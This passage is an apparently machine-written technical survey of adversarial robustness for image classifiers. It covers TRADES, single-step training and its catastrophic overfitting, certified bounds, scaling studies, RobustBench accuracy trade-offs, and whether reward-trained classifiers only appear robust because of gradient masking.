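| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 increases robustness by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4. Raising it further to 5 increases robustness by only 6 more points and lowers clean accuracy by another 5.

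With $\beta = 6$ and a larger network, a WideResNet, TRADES reached 56.6% accuracy under PGD, against 47.0% for Mądry's network. Training details probably explain more of that gap than the loss does. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a WideResNet with each method, using the same optimiser settings and number of epochs (passes over the training set). TRADES led by 1.1 points under 20-step PGD and by 1.2 under AutoAttack.

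### Single-step training and its collapse

The cheapest form of adversarial training replaces PGD with FGSM. One double pass makes the perturbation and another updates the weights, so training costs about twice as much as usual instead of eight times. For years researchers thought this didn't work. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that it can, and also identified how it fails. They trained these networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and attacked them with 50-step PGD from ten random starts:

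| Training attack | Starting point | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Clean image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | Random | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| FGSM | Random | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM | Random | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | – | – | 82.5% | 50.7% |

The FGSM runs took about 12 minutes each, and the PGD run took 69. The zeros are cases of catastrophic overfitting. Training goes well at first, but then accuracy under PGD drops to zero within a few epochs. Clean accuracy stays high, and accuracy under FGSM jumps, sometimes above clean accuracy, so someone who tests only with FGSM would see an improvement.

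In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) examined what a collapsed network has learned. FGSM always moves an image by the same distance, so the network can lower its training loss by getting the answer right only at that distance. They trained a network at 8/255 and tested it with FGSM at other budgets. Its accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, although a smaller budget should be easier to withstand. The decision boundary had curved around the clean image and the FGSM image, leaving a region of wrong answers between them that PGD finds by taking small steps.

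A random start delays the collapse more than it prevents it. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it moved the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. Researchers disagree about why it helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it makes the perturbations more varied, so the network trains on more of the allowed region. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) disputes this, since a version of PGD training modified to test the idea scored as well as the standard version (50.6% against 50.5%). It argues instead that a random start makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and that FGSM's assumption that the loss is linear holds better over a short distance. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes that a random start helps the network recover each time it begins to collapse. FGSM training without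 a random start also stayed robust when the researchers switched to PGD for a few batches at every collapse.

The simplest remedy is to measure PGD accuracy on a few training images and stop training when it falls. Wong and colleagues used this method to preserve some robustness in the first network in their table, but it reached only 38.9% accuracy under PGD and lost 14 points of clean accuracy. Another remedy, GradAlign, penalises the network when the loss gradient points in different directions at nearby inputs. It works, but computing the penalty takes a lot of computation.

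SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, gets similar information almost for free. Single-step training already computes the gradient at the starting point, $g$, to make the perturbation. The weight update can supply the gradient at the perturbed image, $g'$, if it carries its backward pass one layer further. If the loss is close to linear, the two agree. SORA measures their agreement as

$$v = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)^\top g'}{\lVert g \rVert_1},$$

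which equals 1 when $g' = g$. It keeps a running average of $v$ and sets the largest step for the next batch to $0.02/(1-v)$, with a cap of twice the budget. At a budget of 8/255, an average of 0.5 gives a step of about 10/255, and an average of 0 gives about 5/255. The method then draws a random step between zero and this maximum for each pixel value.

On CIFAR-10 the step was almost always at the cap, so adapting it made little difference. Adaptation mattered much more on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, where SORA kept 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack and two earlier remedies for collapse kept 1.9% each. When Teymourian and colleagues removed the adaptive step, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.6% to 17.2%, whereas removing the random draw lowered it by only 0.2 points. They also present variety as important, but this result fits the step-length explanation better.

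Single-step methods can come close to PGD training when the conditions are equal. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained more than twenty methods for 100 epochs on the same networks, without extra data. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18:

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 min |
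| LIET (single-step) | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 min |
| PGD training | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 min |
| PGD training with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 min |

Pan and Yao conclude that single-step methods can match or exceed PGD training. The comparison depends on weight averaging, in which the finished network uses a running average of the weights from training. Pan and Yao helped to design one of the single-step methods, LIET. Compared with PGD training with averaging, LIET is half a point behind on CIFAR-10, slightly behind on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 points ahead on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Its larger advantage is that it takes well under half as long as PGD training on all three datasets.

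Some fast methods are unreliable. ELLE averaged 32.5% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs, which suggests that at least one run collapsed. GradAlign is meant to be faster than PGD training but took longer on Tiny-ImageNet.

### Training with guaranteed bounds

PGD can miss the worst perturbation, so training against it gives no guarantee of robustness. Another method calculates bounds on the network's output that hold for every allowed input, and trains the network to keep those bounds on the correct side of the decision boundary. Interval bound propagation calculates them by passing a box of inputs, meaning a range of values for each input feature, through the network one layer at a time.

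Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, where $z = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.1$ and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For the input $x_1 = 0.5$, $x_2 = 0.4$, $z$ is −0.1. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.1 can change $z$ by at most $0.1 \times (2 + 3) = 0.5$, so $z$ lies between −0.6 and 0.4, and the neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.4. The same calculation for every neuron in the layer gives a range for each input to the next layer, and repeating it layer by layer gives a range for each logit.

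Training then uses the worst combination of logits, with the correct class at the bottom of its range and every other class at the top. The cross-entropy of that combination is at least as large as the loss under any allowed attack. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes and needs no attack steps. But the boxes widen from layer to layer, and in an ordinarily trained network they become too wide to prove anything. Training therefore usually starts with a budget near zero and raises it gradually, so the network can learn weights that keep the boxes narrow.

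Part of the widening comes from treating neurons as independent. Suppose a second neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - 3x_2 + 1.0)$, which is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z + 0.9)$ and ranges from 0.3 to 1.3. Suppose also that the classifier is right whenever the second neuron's output exceeds the first's. Interval bounds guarantee only that the difference is at least $0.3 - 0.4 = -0.1$, which does not rule out a mistake. But the two neurons share their inputs, and the first reaches 0.4 only when the second reaches 1.3.

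CROWN keeps track of this connection by bounding each ReLU with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. For $z$ between −0.6 and 0.4, the first neuron's output never exceeds the line $0.4z + 0.24$. The difference is therefore at least

$$(z + 0.9) - (0.4z + 0.24) = 0.6z + 0.66,$$

which is lowest at $z = -0.6$, where it equals 0.30. This is positive, so no attack within the budget can succeed. In this small example the bound is exact. In a deep network the lines leave some slack too, and tracing them back to the input takes more computation than pushing a box forwards. Some training methods compromise by using interval bounds for the hidden layers and CROWN for the output.

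Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the bounds rule out every wrong answer. True robust accuracy is at least this high, and may be higher because an image can be safe even if the bounds are too loose to prove it. It is at most the accuracy under attack. An exact solver can compute it for a small enough network. Wong and colleagues applied one to a small MNIST network trained with PGD. At a budget of 0.1, the network classified 97.7% of digits correctly under a PGD attack, while the solver proved it correct under every allowed perturbation for 96.7%. PGD had therefore missed a harmful perturbation for about one digit in a hundred. The solver was too slow for a budget of 0.3 or for networks trained on larger images.

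Robustness guarantees have come with lower accuracy. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network from 2018, trained with a related kind of provable bound, scored 27.1% on clean images and 23.5% under PGD. Mądry's network scored 87.3% and 47.0%. The certified network loses little accuracy under attack, mostly because its accuracy on clean images is already low.

### Why robustness takes more data

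A simple model shows why robust training needs more examples. Suppose an image consists of 10,000 values, each averaging +0.2 in one class and −0.2 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 1. A linear classifier can learn from a single labelled image by using the image's values as weights, with the signs reversed if the image belongs to the second class. On a new image, the margin (the score in favour of the right answer) averages $10{,}000 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 400$, with a standard deviation of about 100. The classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time, even though its weights are mostly noise, because the noise largely cancels out in the sum.

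An attacker can prevent that cancellation. As with the linear classifier of 3s and 7s, a perturbation with budget 0.1 lowers the margin by $0.1 \times \lVert w \rVert_1$, and here every noisy weight adds to $\lVert w \rVert_1$. The attack lowers the margin of the classifier trained on one image by about 810, so nearly all its answers become wrong, although it is accurate on clean images. If the classifier instead averages 100 labelled images, the noise in each weight shrinks to a tenth. The attack then lowers the margin by about 200, and the classifier is still almost always right.

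The extra images do not need labels, because the second term of the TRADES loss compares the network's answers on clean and perturbed images without using the correct class. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses this property in a procedure that begins by training an ordinary classifier on the labelled images. That classifier labels a larger unlabelled set, and the robust network then trains on both sets. On the extra images, the robust network's answer under attack is trained to match the ordinary classifier's answer on the clean image.

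If there are no extra photographs, a generative model can produce training images. According to Pan and Yao, leading robust classifiers now train on hundreds of millions of generated images. They exclude generated images from their benchmark because, with so many, some may closely resemble the test set, which would inflate the scores. This possible resemblance is a reason for caution when comparing a method that uses generated data with one that doesn't, but it doesn't show that the gains are false.

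### Scaling up

Larger networks improve robustness even without more data. With plain PGD training on CIFAR-10, Gonçalves and colleagues report 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights, and 48.2% for a WideResNet with 46 million.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 study by Bartoldson and colleagues, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The study trained WideResNets of different sizes on large sets of generated CIFAR-10 images and tested them with AutoAttack and a 40-step PGD attack. Robustness rose with the size of both the network and the dataset, but levelled off near 90%. One reason is that some attacked images also fool people, so the original label may no longer be correct. Poor-quality generated images also limited the benefit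 of adding more.

Zimmerli and colleagues studied 36 existing image models, whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They measured the attack success rate, the share of a model's correctly classified images that it misclassifies after an attack. Averaged over six kinds of attack, the success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower with a tenfold larger training set and 13.4 points lower with a tenfold larger model.

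But larger models usually have larger training sets, so these figures partly measure the same thing. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, they obtained

$$\text{success rate (\%)} = 137.67 - 0.46 \log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53 \log_{10}(\text{weights}).$$

Training a model of the same size on ten times more data lowers the attack success rate by less than half a percentage point. The choice of images seems to matter more than their number. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and attacks on it succeeded 10.3% of the time. Models trained on about 155 times as many images from the web were almost as robust.

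These results don't contradict the case for more data in adversarial training. The attacks used colour changes, geometric masks, unusual drawing styles and similar changes, with no limit on their size and no access to gradients. The 36 models were trained by ordinary methods, without a loss that rewards stability inside a box around each input. The study therefore shows that more ordinary training data gives little protection against visible changes. It doesn't measure how much extra data helps models trained with PGD or TRADES withstand small perturbations.

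### Activation amplification and attenuation

A3, the method that Gonçalves and colleagues proposed in June 2026, adds a small module near the end of the network. The output of a layer consists of many channels, each of which responds to some pattern in the image. The module learns a mask $m$ that selects some of these channels and then computes

$$f = \frac{\ln(1 + s_2)}{\ln(1 + s_1)},$$

where $s_1$ is the total size of all the activations and $s_2$ is the total for the selected channels. In attenuation mode, the module multiplies selected channels by $1 - f$ and the others by $f$. In amplification mode, it multiplies them by $1 + f$ and $2 - f$. If $s_1 = 1000$ and $s_2 = 100$, for example, $f$ is about 0.67. Attenuation then keeps a third of each selected channel and two thirds of each other channel, while amplification enlarges them by factors of 1.67 and 1.33.

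Training uses the amplified network as a bad example. A ranking loss applies whenever the attenuated network does worse on an attacked image than the amplified network does on the clean one. A second loss pulls the attenuated network's logits on clean and attacked images together and pushes them away from those of the amplified network. Training adds both losses to the usual loss of PGD training or TRADES. The finished classifier uses only the attenuation mode.

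The table compares A3 with plain PGD training on the same ResNet-18, using CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255:

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 85.0% | 49.1% | 44.3% |
| PGD training with A3 | 84.4% | 58.7% | 47.3% |
| Same A3 network, module switched off | 85.1% | 51.6% | 46.7% |

A3 adds only 0.27 million weights to a network of 11.17 million. Its gain of 9.5 points under PGD shrinks to 3.0 under AutoAttack, so much of the improvement comes from making PGD less effective. The last row supports this, since switching the module off removes most of the gain under PGD but only 0.6 points under AutoAttack. Most of the 3-point gain therefore comes from training the rest of the network with the extra losses.

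A3 also improves accuracy under AutoAttack in other set-ups, by 3.4 points for the WideResNet with PGD training and 2.3 for the ResNet-18 with TRADES. Weight averaging is a much simpler change and gave PGD training a larger gain, 6 points, in Pan and Yao's benchmark, which starts from almost the same baseline. However, it lowered clean accuracy by 3 points there, compared with 0.7 for A3.

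## What do robust classifiers gain and lose against ordinary ones?

Robust training raises accuracy under attack and usually lowers accuracy on clean images. For example, RobustBench lists an ordinary and a robust WideResNet-28-10, a network with depth 28 and a width multiplier of 10. The ordinary one classifies 94.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 0.0% under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. The robust one, trained with 20 million generated images, scores 92.4% on clean images and 67.3% under the same attack.

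Which network is more accurate overall depends on how often attacks happen. If an attacker alters a fraction $q$ of the inputs, the ordinary network gets $94.8(1-q)$ percent right and the robust one gets $92.4(1-q) + 67.3q$ percent. The ordinary network is more accurate only when $q$ is below about 3.4%.

### The best current scores

The newest CIFAR entries on RobustBench date from 2024, and at least one later result beats them. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) used TRADES and 50 million generated images to train a vision transformer (ViT, a model that processes an image as a sequence of patches). The highest score on ImageNet comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, in which Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a ViT with a billion weights on more than a billion images from the web. They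 used small images and two-step attacks for most of the training, then full-size images and three-step attacks at the end.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| | WideResNet-94-16 (2024) | Robust | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| | ViT-L/2 (2025) | Robust | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | Ordinary | 80.8% | – |
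| | WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | Robust | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| | ViT-L/2 (2025) | Robust | 82.5% | 44.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | XCiT-L12 | Ordinary | 82.7% | – |
| | Swin-L with MeanSparse (2024) | Robust | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| | ViT-g/14 (2024) | Robust | 83.9% | 71.0% |

A dash means that the source for that network gives no score under AutoAttack.

MeanSparse, an operator inserted into an already robust network, would lead the CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench if they were ranked by AutoAttack alone. It raises the robust accuracy of the WideResNet-94-16 in the table from 73.7% to 75.3%. But gradient attacks that use BPDA to get around the operator reduce this to 73.1%, slightly below the same network without it. RobustBench shows the same pattern on CIFAR-100, where accuracy falls from 44.8% to 42.3%. The ImageNet figure for MeanSparse is also based on AutoAttack alone, so it is probably too high.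 Wang and colleagues list 59.6% for a robust Swin-L without the operator.

### The cost depends on the baseline

Papers on robust training usually compare a new model only with earlier robust models, so readers cannot tell how accurate an ordinary model would have been. In July 2026, Bunzel introduced VanillaBench to make this comparison. It subtracts the accuracy of an ordinary reference model from the clean accuracy of each of the 186 robust models. The reference accuracies come from Papers with Code, a site that collects published results, and from papers and code libraries that report ordinary accuracy for a given architecture.

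The table gives the average difference in percentage points. The last column leaves out robust models for which Bunzel found no result from an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture.

| Track | Best ordinary model | Median ordinary model | Same or similar architecture | Same architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
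| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 |

On ImageNet, the loss in accuracy nearly halves when robust models are compared with the median ordinary model instead of the best one, because ordinary models range from 38.1% to 91.0%. On CIFAR-10 the choice hardly matters, since the median ordinary model reaches 98.9%. Bunzel also compared each robust model with the best ordinary model of its own year. This made almost no difference, because the ordinary records date back to 2020 for CIFAR-10 and 2022 for ImageNet.

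Comparing models of the same architecture comes closest to isolating the effect of robust training, but the available baselines are approximate. Of the 184 matches, 94 use a related architecture. For the large WideResNet-70-16, Bunzel substitutes a WideResNet-40-8, which has 95.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. That is lower than the 96.0% he uses for the much smaller WideResNet-28-10, so the substitution probably understates the accuracy lost to robust training.

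The CIFAR-100 comparison seems to err in the other direction. The top model has 75.1% clean accuracy, which Bunzel puts 20.2 points below its ordinary counterpart. This implies a baseline of 95.3%, which is the WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10, the easier dataset. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 scores 80.8% on CIFAR-100, and against that baseline the gap would be about 6 points. The average of 17.5 is therefore likely too large. The figure of 14.0 doesn't have this problem but covers only ten models.

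The accuracy lost to robustness is somewhat uncertain even when both models have the same architecture. The ordinary WideResNet-28-10 scores 94.8% on RobustBench and 96.0% in the paper that Bunzel cites, so the robust version in the opening comparison loses either 2.3 or 3.6 percentage points.

The averages also mix very different models. The 98 networks in the main CIFAR-10 track include four that keep less than 2% accuracy under AutoAttack, and one with provable bounds that gets only 44.7% of clean images right. The ten most robust models in each track are a better guide to how much clean accuracy robust models now lose. They trail the best ordinary model by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10, 21.2 on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet, and the median ordinary model by 5.1, 15.1 and 4.6.

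The comparison is cleaner when one team trains the same network both ways. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) did this in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, using ImageNet and three sizes of XCiT, another vision transformer. The ordinary versions reached 80.4% to 82.7% accuracy, and the researchers estimated that robust training lowered it by about 10 points, close to Bunzel's average of 8.5 for matched architectures.

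### Extra data on one side

By Bunzel's count, about a quarter of the robust models in the two main CIFAR tracks used extra training data. The share is higher if it includes models trained on generated images, which RobustBench does not count as extra data. The top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench trained with 300 million generated images, while the original training set has 50,000 photographs. The ordinary networks of similar design did not train on generated images. If such images would have made them more accurate too, the measured loss of accuracy from robust training is too small.

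Comparisons with the best ordinary models have the opposite problem. The 91.0% reference accuracy on ImageNet comes from CoCa, a model pretrained on billions of images from outside ImageNet. Most of the robust ImageNet models had far less data. Bunzel repeated the calculation, using a Papers with Code label to exclude models that used extra data. The best remaining figure was still 91.0%, so the label evidently missed CoCa.

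Whether a robust classifier looks more or less accurate than ordinary ones can depend on the baseline. The ImageNet model of Wang and colleagues, at 83.9% accuracy, is 1.3 points above the median ordinary model and 7.1 points below the best. The CIFAR-10 network of Wu and colleagues beats the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 by a point but trails the best ordinary model by 3.7. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of robust training on accuracy, which would require training the same network in the ordinary way on the same images.

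### A two-feature example

A small example shows how robustness can cost accuracy even when data is unlimited. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let each input have two features with independent normal noise:

- The first has mean $y$ and variance 1.
- The second has mean $0.2y$ and variance 0.04.

Each mean is one standard deviation from zero, so the two features are equally informative. But the class means are 2 apart on the first feature and only 0.4 apart on the second, so a small change to the second feature can erase or reverse its signal.

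Write $\mu = (1, 0.2)$ for the means and $\Sigma$ for the diagonal matrix of variances. A linear classifier answers with the sign of $w^\top x$. Its margin $y\,w^\top x$ is normally distributed with mean $w^\top\mu$ and variance $w^\top\Sigma w$. An attacker who can move the input by a Euclidean distance $\rho$ lowers the margin by $\rho\lVert w\rVert_2$, so the error rate under attack is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\,\frac{w^\top\mu - \rho\lVert w\rVert_2}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right),$$

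where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The best weights maximise the fraction. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\mu - \rho\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert_2} = c\,\Sigma w, \qquad c = \frac{w^\top\mu - \rho\lVert w\rVert_2}{w^\top\Sigma w}.$$

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no answer, so we can choose their scale to make $c = 1$. With $\tau = \rho/\lVert w\rVert_2$, the equation becomes $(\Sigma + \tau I)w = \mu$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Hence

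$$w = (\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu, \qquad \tau\lVert w\rVert_2 = \rho.$$

Kumano proves that if $\rho$ is smaller than the length of $\mu$, no classifier, linear or not, has a lower error rate under this attack.

Without an attacker, $\tau = 0$ and the weights are $(1/1,\; 0.2/0.04) = (1, 5)$. With $\tau = 1$ they are $(1/2,\; 0.2/1.04) = (0.5, 0.192)$. Their length is 0.536, so these are the best weights against an attacker with radius 0.536. Putting both sets of weights into the formula gives these error rates:

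| Classifier | Weights | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (1, 5) | 7.9% | 69.8% |
| Robust | (0.5, 0.192) | 14.1% | 30.8% |

The attacker moves each input directly against the classifier's weights. With the ordinary classifier, this changes mostly the second feature. For inputs with $y = +1$, the second feature's average drops from 0.2 to −0.33, so it points to the wrong class, while the first feature's average drops only from 1 to 0.89. The robust classifier relies mainly on the first feature, whose average the attacker can lower only to 0.5. But it makes little use of the second feature on clean inputs, where that feature is as informative as the first.

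Both classifiers use the true means and variances, so more training data would not help either of them. Robustness reduces accuracy here because one useful feature has a much smaller scale than the other. If both features had variance 1, $\Sigma + \tau I$ would be a multiple of the identity, and the weights would point in the same direction for every $\tau$, so the ordinary classifier would already be the most robust one.

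### Is the trade-off inherent?

Bunzel describes two positions on the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued from theory that the trade-off is inherent and would remain even with ideal training. Others, including Pang and colleagues (2022) in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, hold that a better definition of robustness or better training can reconcile the two.

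The two-feature example and the striped example that motivates TRADES both support the first position. Kumano proves that, for a family of such problems, the trade-off can persist with infinite data in models that learn from their prompt. Results from Wang and colleagues are also evidence of a trade-off on real images. They kept the network and data fixed and varied only the number of attack steps in the final stage of ImageNet training. Going from one step to three lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 73.0% and raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 50.6% to 52.5%.

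The theory does not show that accuracy and robustness must conflict for photographs, though. In the Gaussian example the classes overlap, so even the best possible classifier makes mistakes on clean inputs. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% accuracy, and people can still recognise most images after an attack at the usual budget. A classifier that is both accurate and fairly robust must therefore be possible, though current training may not be able to find it.

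A lack of data explains much of the cost in practice. Wu and colleagues trained one ViT on CIFAR-10 with different shares of generated images in each batch:

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |

Both scores rise by about 17 points. The extra images also weaken the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness that TRADES controls through $\beta$, its weight on stability. In the earlier ResNet-18 results, each increase in $\beta$ improved robustness somewhat. But with 50 million generated images, raising $\beta$ from 3 to 6 lowered both the ViT's clean accuracy, from 94.4% to 93.1%, and its accuracy under AutoAttack, from 71.3% to 70.7%.

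The variety of training images seems to matter as well as the amount of training. Wang and colleagues replaced the 1.3 million standard ImageNet images with a set of 13 million but kept the number of images processed during training the same. Clean accuracy rose by 1.0 point and accuracy under PGD by 1.4 points.

These gains show that too little data had been limiting both scores. Even so, a network can improve on both and still be less accurate than an ordinary network trained on the same images. The evidence suggests that much of the accuracy loss in older results came from too little data and small networks, but that some loss remains once those are fixed. Its size is uncertain because matched comparisons at the largest scale are lacking.

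Changes of method have had more mixed results. RobustBench allows four comparisons between the networks of Pang and colleagues and those of a 2021 paper, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*. In each comparison, both networks have the same architecture and use a million generated images. Pang's networks have higher clean accuracy in all four, by 0.5 to 2.0 points, but lower robust accuracy in three. They therefore mostly trade robust accuracy for clean accuracy instead of removing the conflict between the two.

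MixedNUTS (2024) improves the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness by blending the outputs of an ordinary classifier and a robust one, with no further training. According to RobustBench, it scores 83.1% on clean CIFAR-100 images and 41.8% under an adaptive attack, while the top single network scores 75.2% and 42.7%. The mixture therefore gains about 8 points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robustness. However, it needs two networks at test time, and it used extra data.

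Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, suggest another reason for this drawback. They found that adversarial training makes a classifier's internal features more stable under attack but less varied. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have more varied features that are already partly robust. They therefore add a term to the training loss that pushes the classifier's features for an attacked image toward the diffusion model's features for a slightly noisy copy of the original. They report higher clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, including when the classifier also trains on generated images.

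Scaling up current methods is unlikely to be a practical way to close the remaining gap in robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance on attacked CIFAR-10 images this way would take too much compute. They measured human performance with only three people, so the target itself is uncertain.

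## Does training a classifier by reward make it harder to attack?

In June 2026, Zou and colleagues tested whether a classifier becomes harder to attack if it learns from rewards instead of labels. They treated classification as a one-step bandit problem, with a reward of 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one, and compared the resulting networks with networks of the same design trained by cross-entropy on the labels. The reward-trained networks appeared far more robust under PGD, but nearly all of that advantage comes from a failure of the attack. A smaller advantage appears when both kinds of network also get adversarial training, and its cause is still unclear.

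### How reward changes the updates

Let $p$ be the probability that the network gives to the correct label. With rewards of 0 and 1, wrong guesses drop out of the policy gradient, as *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows, and the average update follows the gradient of $p$. Cross-entropy training follows the gradient of $\log p$. Osband (2026), in *Planning to Learn*, writes both in terms of the log-odds $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$:

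$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p(1-p)\,\nabla_\theta z, \qquad \nabla_\theta \log p = (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta z .$$

For any one image, cross-entropy and reward training change the weights in the same direction but by different amounts. Cross-entropy makes its largest changes on images that the network gets badly wrong, while reward training makes almost no change on them.

Zou and colleagues soften this difference by making half the guesses uniformly random. With ten classes, the network then guesses correctly with probability $0.05 + 0.5p$. Their loss does not correct for the random guesses, so the average push becomes $(0.05 + 0.5p)(1-p)$:

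| $p$ | Cross-entropy | Reward | Reward with random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The updates are also noisier. Even a network that has learned every label guesses wrong 45% of the time during training, and those images contribute nothing to the update. Zou and colleagues trained for 2,000 epochs by reward and 100 epochs by labels. For a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, this took about 300 minutes and 20 minutes respectively. They attribute the slow progress to this noise and suggest ways to reduce it, but noise is probably not the only cause. Osband removed the noise by computing the policy gradient exactly, but a ResNet-50 trained this way on ImageNet still gave the correct label an average probability of 4.2%, compared with 62% when trained with cross-entropy.

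Policy gradient largely ignores images whose training labels have very low probability under the classifier, which helps when some of the labels are wrong. In Osband's experiments on MNIST, exact policy gradient made more mistakes than cross-entropy when the labels were clean, but fewer once at least 20% of them had been flipped at random. This result doesn't show robustness to altered inputs.

### Results on CIFAR-10

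Zou and colleagues used two small convolutional networks, with four and six layers, and a ResNet-18. They trained each with and without adversarial training, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. These are the accuracies, in percent, of the six-layer network on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean | PGD | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
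| Labels | 90.7 | 5.0 | 15.4 | 13.6 | 11.6 |
| Reward | 88.5 | 55.8 | 16.7 | 13.7 | 12.0 |
| Labels, adversarial | 90.1 | 5.0 | 24.9 | 21.8 | 19.6 |
| Reward, adversarial | 87.6 | 48.6 | 36.3 | 35.4 | 32.4 |

Without adversarial training, a classifier trained by reward is 51 points more accurate under PGD but only 0.1 points more accurate under targeted APGD. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, the reward-trained network is 11 and 12 points more accurate under PGD, respectively, and slightly less accurate under targeted APGD.

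The last column probably gives the accuracy under all of AutoAttack rather than under Square alone. The results for FAB, which the table omits, exactly equal those for targeted APGD on all three datasets, and accuracy never rises from one attack to the next. AutoAttack normally runs each attack only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones, which would produce this pattern. If so, the column cannot support Zou and colleagues' conclusion about attacks without gradients.

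They also tested adversarial images made on one network against another. The reward-trained network had 48.8% accuracy on PGD images made on it, but 8.3% on images made on the label-trained network.

### Small and unstable gradients

To find out why PGD struggled, Zou and colleagues measured the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. On clean images, its average length was 2.16 for the label-trained network and 1.95 for the reward-trained one. The gap was much wider during the attack, when the lengths were about 0.6 and 0.1. They also measured the cosine between gradients at successive steps, which is 1 if they point the same way and negative if they partly oppose each other. It stayed near 0.8 for the label-trained network and fell to about −0.2 for the reward-trained one.

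The cosine matters because opposing steps undo each other. Two steps of length 0.3 move an image 0.57 if their cosine is 0.8, but only 0.38 if it is −0.2. Zou and colleagues prove a general version of this for a whole PGD run and show that smaller gradients lower the limit on how far the loss can rise. They argue that noisy training updates flatten the loss around each image, which makes the gradients smaller and less stable.

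The measurements fit the PGD results, but they do not show that the network has become robust. The version of PGD that Zou and colleagues describe rescales every nonzero gradient to the same length, so a small gradient does not shorten the step. A negative cosine can also mean that the step, fixed at 0.3 in their main experiments, is too long and the attack keeps jumping back and forth across a peak in the loss. APGD-CE uses the same loss but shortens its steps when progress stalls, and it does almost equally well against both networks.

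### Why this is gradient masking

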